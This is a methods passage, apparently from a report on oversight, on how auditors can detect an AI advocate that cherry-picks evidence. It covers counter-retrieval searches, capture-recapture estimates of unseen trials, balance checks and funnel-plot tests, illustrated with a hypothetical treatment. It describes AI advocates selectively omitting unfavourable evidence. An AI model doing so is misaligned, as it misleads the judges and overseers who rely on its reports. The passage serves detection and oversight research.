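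Even judges who notice evidence for the other side may not reach a sound verdict. In *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), the judges often picked a side after listing evidence against it themselves.

Researchers could use the three-document example to test discounting directly. They could show a model the same three documents under each selection rule, vary the number of documents found, and compare the model's stated probabilities with the correct ones. They could then remove the explanation of the rule and check whether the model's replies include a request for it. Telling a judge that the advocate found ten documents and showed three works like a set of placeholders, because it reveals that seven were left out. For a real question such as treatment X, someone must first find out how many documents there are.

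## Counter-retrieval: searching for what the advocate left out

A judge who sees ten cited trials of treatment X cannot tell whether researchers have run 12 trials or 40, so an auditor has to search separately for relevant documents that the advocate left out. This search, called counter-retrieval, gives the auditor a reference pool and a list of omissions. If the auditor searches twice, the overlap between the searches gives a rough estimate of how many documents both missed. The auditor does not need the advocate's cooperation or its search record.

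Most of the method comes from systematic reviewing in medicine. Researchers have tested several of its steps separately, but nobody appears to have published a test of the whole procedure on an AI advocate.

### The procedure

1. Restate the claim as a neutral question and write down which documents will count. "Treatment X prevents relapse" becomes "How does treatment X affect relapse within twelve months, compared with placebo?" The auditor also decides now whether to accept only randomised trials, because anyone who sets that rule after seeing the results can bend it.
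2. Write some queries that lean towards the claim, some that lean against it and some that are neutral.
3. Run every query before looking at the advocate's list, and keep all the results down to a fixed depth, such as the first 50.
4. Merge duplicates so that each trial counts once. A journal article, a conference abstract and a press release may all report the same trial. A shared registration number usually reveals this, and matching hospitals, dates and patient numbers can reveal it when there is no registration number.
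5. Mix in the advocate's documents, remove any sign of who found which, and have a person or model label each trial as favourable, unfavourable or unclear.
6. Bring back the advocate's list and write down every relevant trial missing from it, including the favourable ones.

An auditor who reads the advocate's brief first is likely to reuse its vocabulary, much as Luna copied the user's wrong guess into its queries. Searching before reading the brief also lets the auditor use the advocate's list to test the search. If the search finds nine of the ten trials the advocate cited, it is probably good at finding trials of that kind. But nine of the ten cited trials are favourable, so the test shows little about how well the search finds unfavourable ones.

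*DeepSearchQA* (2026), a set of search tasks that require complete lists, reports that research agents often fail to merge duplicates and list the same item twice under different names.

Hiding the source in step 5 matters because a labeller who knows that the advocate cited a trial may expect it to be favourable. The labeller also needs the full results, since authors sometimes describe a negative result as positive in the abstract. If a language model does the labelling, the auditor should put each document directly into its prompt. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) tested Gemma 4 31B on 50 claims about sports. The model endorsed an outdated claim 14 times when it had to find the right page through a search menu, and never when the same page was in its prompt. In all 14 failures, it had not opened any pages.

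Suppose an auditor follows these steps for treatment X and finds 36 trials, 16 favourable and 20 unfavourable, including all ten that the advocate cited. The list of omissions then contains 26 trials, 7 favourable and 19 unfavourable. Running the queries is quick, and most of the work is reading the 36 reports closely enough to label them.

### Choosing queries and search engines

For treatment X, the queries might look like this:

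| Lean | Example queries |
|---|---|
| For | "treatment X reduces relapse"; "treatment X effective" |
| Against | "treatment X no difference from placebo"; "treatment X trial stopped early" |
| Neutral | "treatment X randomised trial relapse" |

How much the wording of a query matters depends on the search engine. A keyword engine ranks documents by the words they share with the query. An embedding engine converts the query and each document into lists of numbers and ranks documents by how close those numbers are, so it can find a trial that reports "recurrence" when the query says "relapse". But it is poor at distinguishing a statement from its opposite.

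Abrishamchian, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Under Contradiction*, built about 63,000 pairs of documents, each an original and a copy in which a language model had reversed one claim. In one original, for example, a child's white blood cell count returns to normal after an infection, while in the copy it often stays high. They compared how three retrieval methods scored the two versions for the same query. When the edit changed less than 2% of the text, BM25, a standard keyword method, scored the original higher in 84% of pairs, and two embedding models did so in 58% and 56%. Chance would give 50%.

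Near-chance performance partly helps an auditor, because an embedding engine given a neutral query should not rank unfavourable trials far down the list merely because they are unfavourable. But a query for unfavourable trials won't bring many more of them to the top. Keyword search is easier to steer but can miss a trial whose report uses different words, so the auditor should use both.

An embedding engine can return evidence for the wrong side even when the query explicitly asks for one side. In *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval*, the best untrained model received instructions such as "Find statements rejecting", followed by a claim. On one test set, 39.7% of its results were about the right claim but took the wrong side. Adding a standard reranker, a second model that reorders the results, reduced this only to 38.5%. Further training reduced it to 2%, but on another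 test set it raised the share of results that took the right side on the wrong topic from 5.6% to 12.9%. An auditor therefore has to label every result of an "against" query by side, because some may support the claim.

Better ranking by relevance doesn't guarantee a mix of views either, because every document on the first page can be relevant and support the same side. Yang and colleagues point out that systems that combine keyword and embedding search, or rerank the results, are still designed only to find relevant documents.

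Some recent systems try to diversify search results directly. *DIVERGE* (2026) starts from an answer with a particular viewpoint, has a model write a question that the answer would fit, and searches with that question. An auditor could begin with "Treatment X works only while patients keep taking it" and get "Do patients relapse after stopping treatment X?" This question could find trials that a search for "treatment X ineffective" would miss.

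*CounterRefine* (2026) drafts an answer, searches again using both the question and the draft, and then revises the answer. A judge could use the advocate's conclusion as the draft. But a query that contains the conclusion may retrieve more support for it, so this search should follow and supplement the blind ones.

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation Must Move Beyond Factual Grounding to Represent Diverse Opinions* (2026) measured how widely sentiment varied among the top 20 results. Its method, called opinion enrichment, increased the spread by 21.4% with embedding search alone and by 26.8% with embedding and keyword search combined. Without enrichment, adding keyword search raised the spread only from 8.93 to 9.12. The gain from enrichment ranged from 6% to 39% depending on the type of question, so an auditor should ask the same thing in several ways. A wider spread of sentiment is only a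 rough guide to whether a search has found the trials with contrary results.

### Following citations in both directions

An auditor who has found some trials can find others by checking each trial's reference list for earlier papers and searching a citation index for later papers that cite it.

Reference lists can introduce citation bias into the reference pool, but forward searching avoids part of this problem. A new trial of treatment X will usually cite the best-known earlier trial, whatever the new one found. The auditor can therefore find an unfavourable trial through a famous favourable one, even if nobody has cited the unfavourable trial. The search works best when it starts from both favourable and unfavourable trials in the auditor's own results, because starting from the advocate's ten would again favour one part of the literature.

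Checking references works well alongside a database search. In *The optimal approach for retrieving systematic reviews*, Heinen, Goossen and Lunny tested ways of finding 2,276 known reviews. Searching the medical database MEDLINE and checking references found 95.5% of them, and adding a second database, Epistemonikos, raised this to 98.1%. Of the 44 reviews still missing, 34 were from journals in China. A search that finds nearly all the reviews can therefore still miss much of one part of the literature.

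### Running the advocate on the opposite side

The auditor can also assign the same AI system the opposite position, with the same search tool and limits, and compare the two sets of citations. This side-swap measures how much the assigned position changes what the system cites. It also quickly produces a list of contrary documents, because the system is now arguing the other side.

One run on each side isn't enough, because small differences early in a search can grow, and two runs of an advocate may diverge for reasons unrelated to its position. When Xiao and colleagues ranked the same documents in opposite orders, each pair of searches started with the same query, but by the fourth round 63.9% of the pairs had sent different queries and 75.0% had selected a different sequence of documents.

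The auditor therefore needs several runs on each side. Suppose three runs for treatment X cite nine, eight and nine favourable trials out of ten, and three runs against it cite two, three and two. The averages are 87% and 23%, a difference of about 63 percentage points. Runs on the same side differ by at most 10 points, so the assigned position clearly affects the citations.

In another experiment, Xiao and colleagues compared an agent's choice of documents with random choice, running each condition three times. The effect of the agent's choices on the average direction of the evidence was moderately consistent across runs, with an intraclass correlation of about 0.68 (1 would be perfect agreement). The effect of letting the agent decide when to stop was barely consistent, at about 0.10. Three runs may therefore be enough to detect a strong preference for one side's documents, but probably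 not a tendency to stop early.

Xiao and colleagues also prove that an estimate of what the whole pool supports cannot measure how a change in the search affects what the agent reads. The side-swap does show the effect of the assignment, but the combined citations from both sides are a poor guide to the pool. Suppose a literature has 50 favourable trials. Two cherry-pickers who each cite ten trials for opposite sides will produce a roughly even split whether the literature has 12 unfavourable trials or 50.

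Running the system with no assigned side also helps. "Treatment X prevents relapse" and "treatment X does not prevent relapse" share most of their words, so both may lead to similar queries. A neutral question shows what the system finds without either phrase. Six advocate runs and three neutral ones use nine times as much computation as the original search. The comparison also requires access to the same model and instructions, which an outside judge may not have.

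### Estimating how many trials are still missing

The auditor's searches will also miss trials. Capture-recapture, a method biologists developed to count fish and birds, estimates how many by comparing the results of two independent searches.

Suppose search A finds 30 trials of treatment X, search B finds 24, and 18 trials appear in both. Search A therefore found 18 of B's 24 trials, or 75%. If B's trials are a fair sample of the pool, A also found about 75% of the whole pool, so its 30 trials imply a pool of 40:

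estimated pool = 30 × 24 ÷ 18 = 40

Together the searches found 30 + 24 − 18 = 36 different trials, which leaves about four unseen.

Spoor, Airey and colleagues (1996), in *Use of the capture-recapture technique*, applied this method to trial reports in *Diabetic Medicine*. They compared a MEDLINE search with a hand search of nearly eleven years of issues. They estimated that there were 160 reports in total and that both searches had missed two of them (95% confidence interval 0 to 6). The MEDLINE search missed some reports because they were poorly indexed or their abstracts did not describe the study design.

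With small numbers, the simple formula can be misleading. If both searches find exactly the same trials, it implies that nothing is missing, and if they have no trials in common, the estimate is infinite. Webster and Kemp (2012), in *Estimating Omissions from Searches*, derived a better estimate for two searchers who each look for everything:

missing trials ≈ (found only by A + 1) × (found only by B + 1) ÷ found by both

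For treatment X, this gives 13 × 7 ÷ 18, or about 5.1 missing trials. The estimated standard deviation is about 3.6, so one to nine missing trials would be unsurprising. A report that says "about four trials missing" should include that range.

#### Estimating each side separately

All these formulas assume that every trial is equally easy to find. Webster and Kemp warn that they fail worst when one group is much harder to find than the rest, because both searchers miss it and conclude that they have found nearly everything. Unfavourable trials could easily be such a group. The auditor can partly allow for this by making a separate estimate for each side:

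| Direction | Search A | Search B | Both | Found in total | Estimated pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 14 | 10 | 8 | 16 | 17.5 |
| Unfavourable | 16 | 14 | 10 | 20 | 22.4 |
| All | 30 | 24 | 18 | 36 | 40 |

Here the searches have missed about two trials on each side, so the omissions do not change the balance much. If the estimates had been 17 favourable and 35 unfavourable, the auditor would know that the reference pool leaned towards treatment X. But splitting the trials makes each estimate less certain, because it is based on fewer trials.

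#### Why a shared search engine makes the estimate too low

Suppose 60 trials of treatment X exist, but the search engine indexes only 40. Two people could search it independently, find 30 and 24 trials with 18 in common, and estimate from the overlap a total of 40. That estimate would be correct for the trials the engine indexes, but it would omit the 20 that neither person could have found.

A shared engine can also make the searches overlap more than independent searches would. If it ranks the same famous trials first for everyone, the two searches might have 22 trials in common instead of 18. The estimate then falls to 30 × 24 ÷ 22, or about 33. Because the searches have already found 32, the auditor would wrongly conclude that they were nearly complete. According to *Estimating Absolute Web Crawl Coverage From Longitudinal Set Intersections* (2026), Steve Lawrence and Lee Giles recognised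 this problem in 1998, when they used the overlap between six search engines to estimate the size of the web. Even different engines tended to find the same pages, so Lawrence and Giles treated their result as a lower bound.

The formula can also overestimate the pool if one search uses queries for the claim and the other uses queries against it, because the two should find different trials and so overlap too little. If the "for" queries found 18 trials and the "against" queries found 20, with four in common, the formula would estimate a pool of 90. Each search therefore needs to include all three kinds of query.

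Searching different kinds of sources helps more than rewording the query. Bennett, Latham and colleagues compared databases, experts and hand searching in a review of strength training for older people, in *Capture-recapture is a potentially useful method for assessing publication bias*. Experts may know of a trial that no database indexes properly. For treatment X, search A could use a keyword database and search B could use an embedding engine and a trial registry. A different person or model could run each search.

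#### When the estimate is too uncertain to use

More sources allow more elaborate models, but those models can disagree. *Regularization approaches in clinical biostatistics* describes two analyses of the same literature search on blocked bile duct stents. One estimated 82 missing articles (95% confidence interval 52 to 128) and the other 127 (86 to 186).

Weak searches make the estimate almost useless. *TaxoBench* (2026) compared the papers that research agents found with those that experts had cited in published surveys. The best of seven agents, o3, found 20.9% of the experts' papers, and three newer agents found at most 25.1% when given a neutral description of the topic. The newer agents did better mainly because they listed more papers, and a larger share of those papers was wrong. If two agents each found 10 of the 40 trials of treatment X, they would share two or three on average.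 The estimated total would be 100 trials if they shared one, 50 if they shared two and 33 if they shared three. A question about a single treatment should be easier than a broad survey, but an auditor should not assume that an agent searched thoroughly because its report is long.

### When to stop searching

When an agent's search stops turning up anything new, the agent may have found everything or may be repeating the same mistake. *DeepSearchQA* treats this as a test of reasoning, because the agent has to work out whether something doesn't exist or just hasn't been found yet.

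An auditor can stop searching when the capture-and-recapture estimate suggests that little is missing. Kastner, Straus and colleagues (2009), in *The capture–mark–recapture technique can be used as a stopping rule*, tested this on a completed review of computer tools for managing osteoporosis. After full reading, the review had 42 relevant articles out of an estimated 49. When they counted every article that looked potentially relevant from its title and abstract, it had 1,246 out of an estimated 1,838. Including these looser matches made the search look much less complete, so an auditor should estimate the pool only after removing irrelevant documents.

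*Citation Analysis with Mark-and-Recapture* (2015) instead compares the rankings of two academic search engines and stops when reading further down both lists adds little information. This needs less work, but if both engines rank the same famous trials first, the search will look complete too soon.

Another approach is to stop searching when the evidence is sufficient for the decision the auditor has to make. *Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews* (2026) takes this approach. It notes that most methods aim to find a fixed share of the relevant documents, such as 70%, which can force reviewers to keep reading after the answer has stopped changing.

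Suppose the auditor of treatment X has found 16 favourable and 20 unfavourable trials and estimates that five are missing. Even if all five were favourable, only 21 of 41 trials would favour the treatment, so more searching is unlikely to make the advocate's nine out of ten look representative. But if the question is whether most trials are favourable, the auditor should keep searching, because those five could change the answer.

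The auditor needs to choose the stopping rule before searching, because stopping as soon as they have enough unfavourable trials to undermine the advocate's case would also make the search one-sided.

### Automatic systems for finding omissions

Researchers have automated parts of this work for news, where many outlets cover the same event and comparing their articles reveals what each left out. Jaradat and colleagues built an early system for this in 2024. Annotators read a neutral article about an event and rated the importance of statements from other outlets. The researchers then trained language models to make the same judgement. The system counts an important statement as omitted from an article if the article contains nothing similar.

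Detection depended heavily on comparing the statement with other coverage. A small model given only the statement had an F1 score of 0.617. F1 combines the share of flagged items that are correct with the share of true cases the system finds, and 1 is perfect. Adding 100 words from a neutral article raised the model's score to 0.870. The best model reached 0.887 with 500 words. A combined summary of one left-leaning and one right-leaning article worked about as well as a neutral article, which suggests that an auditor can use opposing sources when no neutral one exists.

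The results were less clear when they ran the system on 2,453 other events. Outlets with more omissions tended to have stronger political bias ratings, but the correlations were only 0.28 and 0.32, and neither was statistically significant. Left-wing outlets missed an average of 15.1 important statements per event, compared with 8.4 for the two centrist outlets. Because centrist outlets also omit important statements, the number of omissions alone is poor evidence of bias.

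#### Reasoning about missing context

Two newer systems use omissions to decide whether a post or article is misinformation. *Reasoning About the Unsaid* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced OmiGraph, which finds similar news articles from the previous few days and splits them into sentences. It then uses a language model to assess whether the original item left out what each sentence reports, and why. A neural network combines these assessments with an existing misinformation detector.

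Adding OmiGraph to nine detectors raised their F1 scores, averaged over true and false items, by about five points. One detector, based on the language model BERT, improved from 0.711 to 0.753 on English posts and from 0.785 to 0.841 on Chinese posts. False items more often left out comparisons and the views of affected people, while true items more often simplified a complex issue. An auditor could look for missing comparisons first, since a report that 30% of patients on treatment X relapsed means little without the relapse rate on placebo.

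However, much of the improvement did not require outside articles. When Wang and colleagues had a language model guess what an English post had left out, the BERT-based detector still reached 0.734, or 0.742 if the model was also given a list of common types of omission. Over half the gain therefore came from guesses, perhaps because the model had learned what misleading posts typically leave out. Guesses could help an auditor write queries, but the auditor can't list them as omissions, because no document supports them.

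*Latent Causal Void* (Li, Jian and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses a language model to write out what a post omits. The system finds three related articles from the previous week and compares each one with every sentence of the post. For each pair, the model writes a short phrase describing something the article reports and the sentence does not, or indicates that nothing is missing. The system scored 0.786 on English posts and 0.887 on Chinese posts, compared with OmiGraph's best scores of 0.761 and 0.859. Without the retrieved articles, the system's English score fell by 4.4 points.

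This output would be more useful to an auditor than a general warning, because the auditor can check a phrase like "A trial of 600 patients found no benefit" against the trial report. But the English posts averaged only about 1.4 sentences each. In a longer brief, the model might report a fact as missing from one sentence when it appears in the next, so the auditor would have to check each phrase against the whole brief.

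Both systems were scored on whether they correctly identified misinformation, so the scores do not show how many real omissions either system found or how many it reported wrongly. A brief for treatment X that left out 21 unfavourable trials would also differ from most of their training examples, because all of its statements could be true and nobody would have labelled it false news.

### What can go wrong

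For almost any claim, a search for contrary evidence will return something, even if it is only a study in mice, a trial that used a tenth of the usual dose, or an opinion piece with no data. If the auditor counts these as omissions, a fair advocate will look biased. The auditor has to apply the rule from step 1 equally to both sides, and should record why each excluded document failed it. Study quality also matters, since an advocate may have had good reason to leave out a badly run trial. But if it left out the unfavourable badly run trials and kept the favourable ones, that still suggests selection.

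Someone may also have planted contrary pages. A company that sells a rival to treatment X could publish dozens of accurate articles about X's failures, and the "against" queries would find them easily. Earlier AI-written briefs posted online can have the same effect by accident. Counting trials instead of pages removes most of this padding, because 30 articles about one failed trial add only one item to the pool. The auditor still has to trace each page back to a trial report or registry entry, and set aside any page that leads to neither.

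Counter-retrieval cannot recover results that nobody has made public. A registry may show that researchers completed a trial of treatment X four years ago and never reported the outcome. The auditor should list that trial separately, because its results could favor either side and the advocate could not have cited them. Capture-recapture has the same limit, since it can only estimate the number of documents that at least one of the searches had some chance of finding.

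The auditor's model may also make the same mistakes as the advocate's. *Retrieved but Not Read* examined whether prompts that Luna failed with its own search also caused failures when models worked from a fixed set of search results. For seven of nine types of failure, these prompts did so more often than chance would explain, with odds ratios between 1.84 and 6.46. A control comparison found no such link (odds ratio 1.05). Using another company's model is therefore worthwhile, but agreement between the two models is not independent confirmation. If both skip trials with dull titles, their searches will overlap heavily and the estimate of missing trials will be too low.

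A person can check for blind spots that the models share by searching part of the literature by hand. For treatment X, they might read every issue that two specialist journals published over a few years and see whether the models found all the trials there. This takes hours, so it makes sense mainly when the decision is important. Even with a complete pool of evidence, the models still have to read it well, because models that open counter-evidence do not always reach more accurate answers.

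## Testing whether the cited evidence is a fair sample

An auditor who has a reference pool can compare its mix of favourable and unfavourable documents with the mix in the advocate's list. This comparison, called a balance check, takes a few minutes once somebody has labelled the documents, and it works for any kind of source. An auditor can also run statistical tests on the cited trials alone to detect signs that others are missing. These tests don't require a pool, but they need numerical results and cannot show who left the trials out.

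### The balance check

Gøtzsche (1987) illustrated the idea with an example in *Reference bias in reports of drug trials*. An article on the anti-inflammatory drug ketoprofen cites three earlier trials of it, two of them positive. It could also have cited two more, neither of them positive. Two-thirds of the cited trials are positive but only two-fifths of the available ones are, so the reference list favours ketoprofen.

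An auditor also needs to know how far a list leans and whether chance could explain it. In the earlier example, the auditor found 36 of the 40 trials of treatment X, 16 favourable and 20 unfavourable. Suppose another auditor also finds 36, but with 14 favourable and 22 unfavourable. All four trials that this auditor missed are favourable, so the reference pool makes the advocate look worse than it should. The advocate cited nine favourable trials and one unfavourable trial:

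| Result | Cited | Not cited | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 9 | 5 | 14 |
| Unfavourable | 1 | 21 | 22 |

The favourability gap for this pool is

9/14 − 1/22 ≈ 0.60

The odds of citation are 9 to 5 for a favourable trial and 1 to 21 for an unfavourable one, so the odds ratio is

(9 × 21) ÷ (5 × 1) ≈ 38

For comparison, human authors in the bisphenol A literature had an odds ratio of about 1.5.

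Finally, the auditor can work out how often a random draw of ten trials would include nine or more favourable ones. There are 254,186,856 ways to choose ten trials from 36. In 44,044 of them, nine trials are favourable and one is unfavourable, and in 1,001 all ten are favourable. The chance is therefore

45,045 ÷ 254,186,856 ≈ 0.0002

or about one draw in 5,600. Statisticians call this calculation Fisher's exact test, and a spreadsheet can do it. The result is not the probability that the advocate is innocent. It shows only that a random draw is a very poor explanation for the list.

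The chance calculation also distinguishes the pool of 40 trials from the pool of 12, which the favourability gap could not do. Ten of the 12 trials are favourable, so a random ten from that pool would include nine or more favourable trials about 32% of the time. The advocate's list would therefore not be unusual for that pool.

### Unseen trials and ordinary preferences

The auditor does not know the results of the four unseen trials. The cautious assumption is that all four were favourable and the advocate cited none of them. The odds ratio then falls to (9 × 21) ÷ (9 × 1) = 21, and the chance rises to about 0.001.

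A random draw may also be too strict a standard, because human authors with no assigned side cite significant results about 1.6 times as often as other results. An advocate could have picked up that preference from the literature. The auditor's calculation can allow for this by giving every favourable trial 1.6 times the odds of being cited.

| Assumption | Odds ratio of the list | Chance of nine or more favourable trials |
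|---|---|---|
| Pool as found, random draw | 38 | 0.0002 |
| Four more favourable trials, all uncited | 21 | 0.001 |
| Pool as found, ordinary preference for favourable trials | 38 | 0.002 |
| Four more favourable trials and the ordinary preference | 21 | 0.009 |

Even with both allowances, fewer than one search in a hundred would produce this list. A random draw would have a 5% chance of producing it only if the auditor's search had missed 24 favourable trials and no unfavourable ones. A search that poor should already have shown up in the capture-recapture estimate.

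### Why an even split is the wrong target

A fair list has roughly the same proportion of favourable trials as the reference pool. In this pool, 14 of the 36 trials are favourable, so a fair list of ten would include about four (10 × 14/36 ≈ 3.9). A random draw of ten would include between two and six favourable trials about 95% of the time. A list with five trials on each side would pass, but only because this pool is fairly close to even.

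Suppose instead that 36 of the 40 trials were favourable. A list could not then cite five on each side, because only four were unfavourable. A short list that included all four would still suggest a serious dispute where there is hardly any. This is false balance, giving a minority of the evidence as much room as the majority, and it misleads a judge as surely as cherry-picking does. If every trial carries the same weight, a list with equal numbers for and against leaves the judge at even odds, even when favourable trials outnumber unfavourable ones 36 to 4 in the full pool.

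Some systems aim for an even split. Yang and colleagues designed a filter that sits between a search engine and a language model and passes on five documents: two for a position, two against it and one neutral. The filter starts with the top 20 results and continues as far as the fiftieth if one side has too few documents. They built it for controversial questions that have no accepted answer, where equal space for each side is a reasonable aim. If there were 36 favourable trials and four unfavourable ones, the same filter would search further down the results for unfavourable trials and then give them as much space as the favourable ones.

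The right target is therefore the mix in the reference pool, whatever that is. An auditor without a reference pool has no target and should not use an even split of five and five instead.

### Quality, relevance and size

Removing badly run trials from the pool before counting is the simplest way to avoid penalising an advocate for leaving them out. Gøtzsche counted only double-blind trials, in which neither the patients nor their doctors know who is taking which drug.

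An auditor who wants to keep the weaker trials can run the balance check separately for well-run and badly run ones. Here are two ways in which the same totals could arise:

| Trials | Available, case A | Cited, case A | Available, case B | Cited, case B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well run | 10 for, 2 against | 9 for, 1 against | 7 for, 11 against | 5 for, 1 against |
| Badly run | 4 for, 20 against | None | 7 for, 11 against | 4 for, 0 against |

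In case A, the advocate cited only well-run trials, most of them favourable. Ten trials drawn at random from the 12 well-run ones would include nine or more favourable ones about 32% of the time, so selecting for quality is enough to explain the list. In case B, the advocate also cited badly run trials, but only favourable ones. If the auditor draws six well-run and four badly run trials at random, the chance of getting nine or more favourable ones is about 0.02%, the same as before the adjustment for quality.

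The result of this test depends on who decides which trials are badly run. An advocate can nearly always find a fault in a trial it has left out, so the auditor should set the quality rule in advance, like the rule on which documents count. The rater should see only the description of each trial's methods, and should ignore the journal's prestige because where a trial is published may depend on what it found.

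Differences in quality may explain little of why studies that report significant results or harm are cited more often. When Urlings and colleagues adjusted for study design in the bisphenol A literature, the odds ratio for citation fell only from 1.57 to 1.48 for statistically significant studies, and it rose from 1.57 to 1.65 for studies whose authors concluded that the chemical was harmful. But study design is a crude measure of quality, because a large, careful survey and a small, careless one can have the same design.

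Authors might also have ignored some trials as irrelevant because the comparison drug was not sold in their country, so Gøtzsche repeated his analysis using only trials whose comparison drug the authors had themselves used or cited. The reference lists still leaned towards the new drug more often than against it, by 30 to 19, but chance could now explain the difference. The narrower rule had also left fewer trials to choose from, and an auditor who keeps narrowing the rule can eventually make any advocate look fair. In 53 of the 111 articles, up from 35 under the wider rule, all the remaining trials had the same result, so the list could not lean either way.

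Counting trials also ignores their size. In Gøtzsche's 2021 history of research on aprotinin, a drug that reduces the need for blood transfusions during surgery, one trial was 28 times as large as the median trial, yet only 7 of 44 later reports cited it. Leaving out a trial that large removes much of the evidence but barely changes the count, so the auditor should also compare numbers of patients. If the advocate's ten trials enrolled 900 of the 7,200 patients in the reference pool, they account for 28% of the trials but only 12.5% of the patients.

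### Adding one contrary citation

An advocate can easily pass a test that only asks whether a list includes both sides, such as the one that Narayanan Venkit and colleagues used. The balance check is harder to satisfy, because the result changes gradually as the advocate adds contrary evidence:

| Favourable trials among the ten cited | Chance of at least that many in a random draw |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.000004 |
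| 9 | 0.0002 |
| 8 | 0.003 |
| 7 | 0.02 |
| 6 | 0.11 |

To get above a 5% threshold, the advocate for treatment X would have to cite four unfavourable trials. This would help the judge, who would learn about three more trials that found no benefit.

However, a list of six favourable and four unfavourable trials is still 60% favourable, compared with 39% for the reference pool. An auditor can't distinguish this lean from chance with only ten citations. Shorter lists are even harder to judge. Even if an advocate cited only three trials, all favourable, three trials drawn at random from the same pool would match that about 5% of the time.

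The advocate also chooses which unfavourable trials to include. It could cite the four smallest or oldest and leave out a recent trial of 600 patients. Counting patients would reveal part of this, but the auditor still has to read how the advocate describes each trial.

### Checking many lists from one advocate

A lean too weak to detect in one reference list can become clear across many, as it did in the drug trial reports that Gøtzsche analysed. The pattern was strongest where authors had the most trials to choose from. When they could cite at least eight trials, 23 lists leaned towards the new drug and 7 against it. When they could cite only one to three, no lean was possible in 26 of 40 articles.

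Gøtzsche and a colleague later applied the same check to 38 review articles that recommended physical measures against house dust mites for people with asthma. Of these, 27 cited a higher share of favourable trials than the literature contained, one cited a lower share and ten were neutral. The trial that the reviews cited most often had only seven patients in each group.

An auditor can test an AI advocate by giving it 20 questions and counting how many of its citation lists favor its assigned side more than the reference pool of studies does. If each list were equally likely to lean either way, 16 or more would favor the assigned side only about 0.6% of the time. The auditor should assign the advocate to argue for the claim in ten questions and against it in the other ten. A general preference for positive studies would then tilt the lists towards the assigned side in half of the questions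 and away from it in the other half, so the auditor would not mistake it for bias towards the assigned side. Building the 20 reference pools takes the most work.

### Mistakes in the labels

The balance check depends on labelling which way each trial came out, and a model that does the labelling will get some trials wrong. Yang and colleagues trained a classifier to label documents as for, against or neutral, and it was right about 90.5% of the time on 588 one-sided documents about topics it had not seen in training. It recognised neutral documents very well, and most of its errors swapped "for" and "against". A swap distorts the balance more than a wrong neutral label would, because it takes a document from one side and adds it to the other.

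With only ten citations, a single error can matter:

| Labelling error | Odds ratio | Chance of a list at least this favourable |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38 | 0.0002 |
| One uncited unfavourable trial labelled favourable | 30 | 0.0004 |
| One cited favourable trial labelled unfavourable | 17 | 0.001 |
| Nine uncited unfavourable trials labelled favourable | 7.7 | 0.05 |

An error in a cited trial changes the result more than an error in an uncited one, so the auditor should check the ten cited trials by hand first.

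The last row shows what might happen if the labeller relied on abstracts and counted nine of the 22 unfavourable trials as favourable. That is about 40%, which is also the share of negative results that authors interpreted as positive in the literature on swimming and asthma. The pool would then appear to have 23 favourable trials and 13 unfavourable ones, and a heavily selected list would look almost acceptable.

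Labelling errors unrelated to whether the advocate cited a trial usually make a lopsided list look fairer, so they are more likely to hide selection than to suggest it where there was none. For example, if a labeller flips the labels on 10% of the trials at random, the favourability gap for treatment X falls on average from 0.60 to roughly 0.47.

*LLM-Assisted Stance Detection in Scientific Discourse* (2026) shows one way to test a labeller. An expert labelled 251 quotations from 15 articles on cognitive science. The researchers used 201 to develop the model's instructions and kept 50 for a final test. Fifty quotations give only a rough estimate of accuracy. If a model labels 45 of them correctly, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 79% to 96%. The researchers also point out that the labels came from a single expert, which makes the labels a reference for comparison and not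 an established truth.

People with the right training also disagree. Cho and colleagues report that when three annotators with Swiss legal training judged whether summaries favoured a party, their agreement was 0.47 in criminal cases and 0.28 in private ones, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. A trial with one stated main outcome should be easier to label than a court summary. If two labellers disagree about a trial, the auditor can run the balance check with each label and see whether the conclusion changes.

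### Tests that need only the cited trials

Building a reference pool takes time, and a judge may have only the advocate's ten trials. Statisticians have long faced a similar problem with published research, and two of their methods involve checking the available trials for signs that others are missing.

#### Funnel plots and Egger's test

A funnel plot is a chart with one point for each trial. The horizontal axis gives the estimated effect of the treatment, and the vertical axis gives the trial's precision, with the largest trials at the top. Estimates from small trials vary more by chance, so their points spread out at the bottom and the points together form an upside-down funnel. If somebody has removed small trials with disappointing results, one of the funnel's bottom corners is empty.

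Egger, Davey Smith and colleagues turned this picture into a calculation in *Bias in meta-analysis detected by a simple, graphical test* (1997). For each trial, they divided the estimated effect by its standard error, which measures how much the estimate could vary by chance. They then fitted a straight line:

effect ÷ standard error = a + b × (1 ÷ standard error)

Multiplying both sides by the standard error makes the meaning clearer:

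effect = b + a × standard error

Here b is the effect that an extremely large trial would find, and a measures how much the estimated effect changes as trials get less precise. If small and large trials find the same effect on average, a is close to zero.

Suppose treatment X does nothing, and the advocate cites only small and medium trials that barely reached statistical significance. In each trial, the estimated benefit is about twice the standard error, so the left side of the first equation is about 2. The fitted line is therefore flat, with a about 2 and b about 0. The average of the cited trials shows a benefit, but the regression suggests that a very large trial would find none.

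Egger and colleagues tested the method on eight medical questions, each addressed by a meta-analysis, which statistically combines several trials, and by a later large trial. On four questions, the meta-analysis had found a larger benefit than the large trial, and on the other four the results agreed. The test detected asymmetry in three of the four meta-analyses that disagreed with the large trial and in none of the four that agreed. The one it missed had included only six trials, and asymmetry appeared once the researchers added nine more.

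But asymmetry has many possible causes. Sterne, Sutton and colleagues, in *Recommendations for examining and interpreting funnel plot asymmetry in meta-analyses*, list publication bias, citation bias, selective reporting, poor methods in small trials, real differences between the patients in small and large trials, and chance. For example, small trials of magnesium after a heart attack had found fewer deaths, but a very large trial found no benefit. The funnel plot of these trials is clearly asymmetric. But many of the small trials that favoured magnesium had results that were not statistically significant, so a preference for publishing significant results cannot fully explain the asymmetry. Weak methods in the small trials, or improvements in ordinary care by the time of the large trial, are plausible alternatives.

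Sterne and colleagues advise against using these tests on fewer than ten trials, or on trials of similar size. The ten trials of treatment X only just meet the minimum number. Researchers still run such tests on fewer trials, but some interpret the results carefully. *Electromyographic biofeedback-assisted pelvic floor muscle training for female stress urinary incontinence* reports a significant Egger's test (p = 0.012) from eight trials. Its authors did not attribute this to publication bias, because one large trial with almost no effect and several small trials with larger effects could have produced the same result.

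An advocate can also avoid the funnel-plot test by citing only trials of similar size. If it cites ten favourable trials of about 200 patients each, their points lie at almost the same height on the plot, so there is no funnel shape to examine.

#### Too many successes

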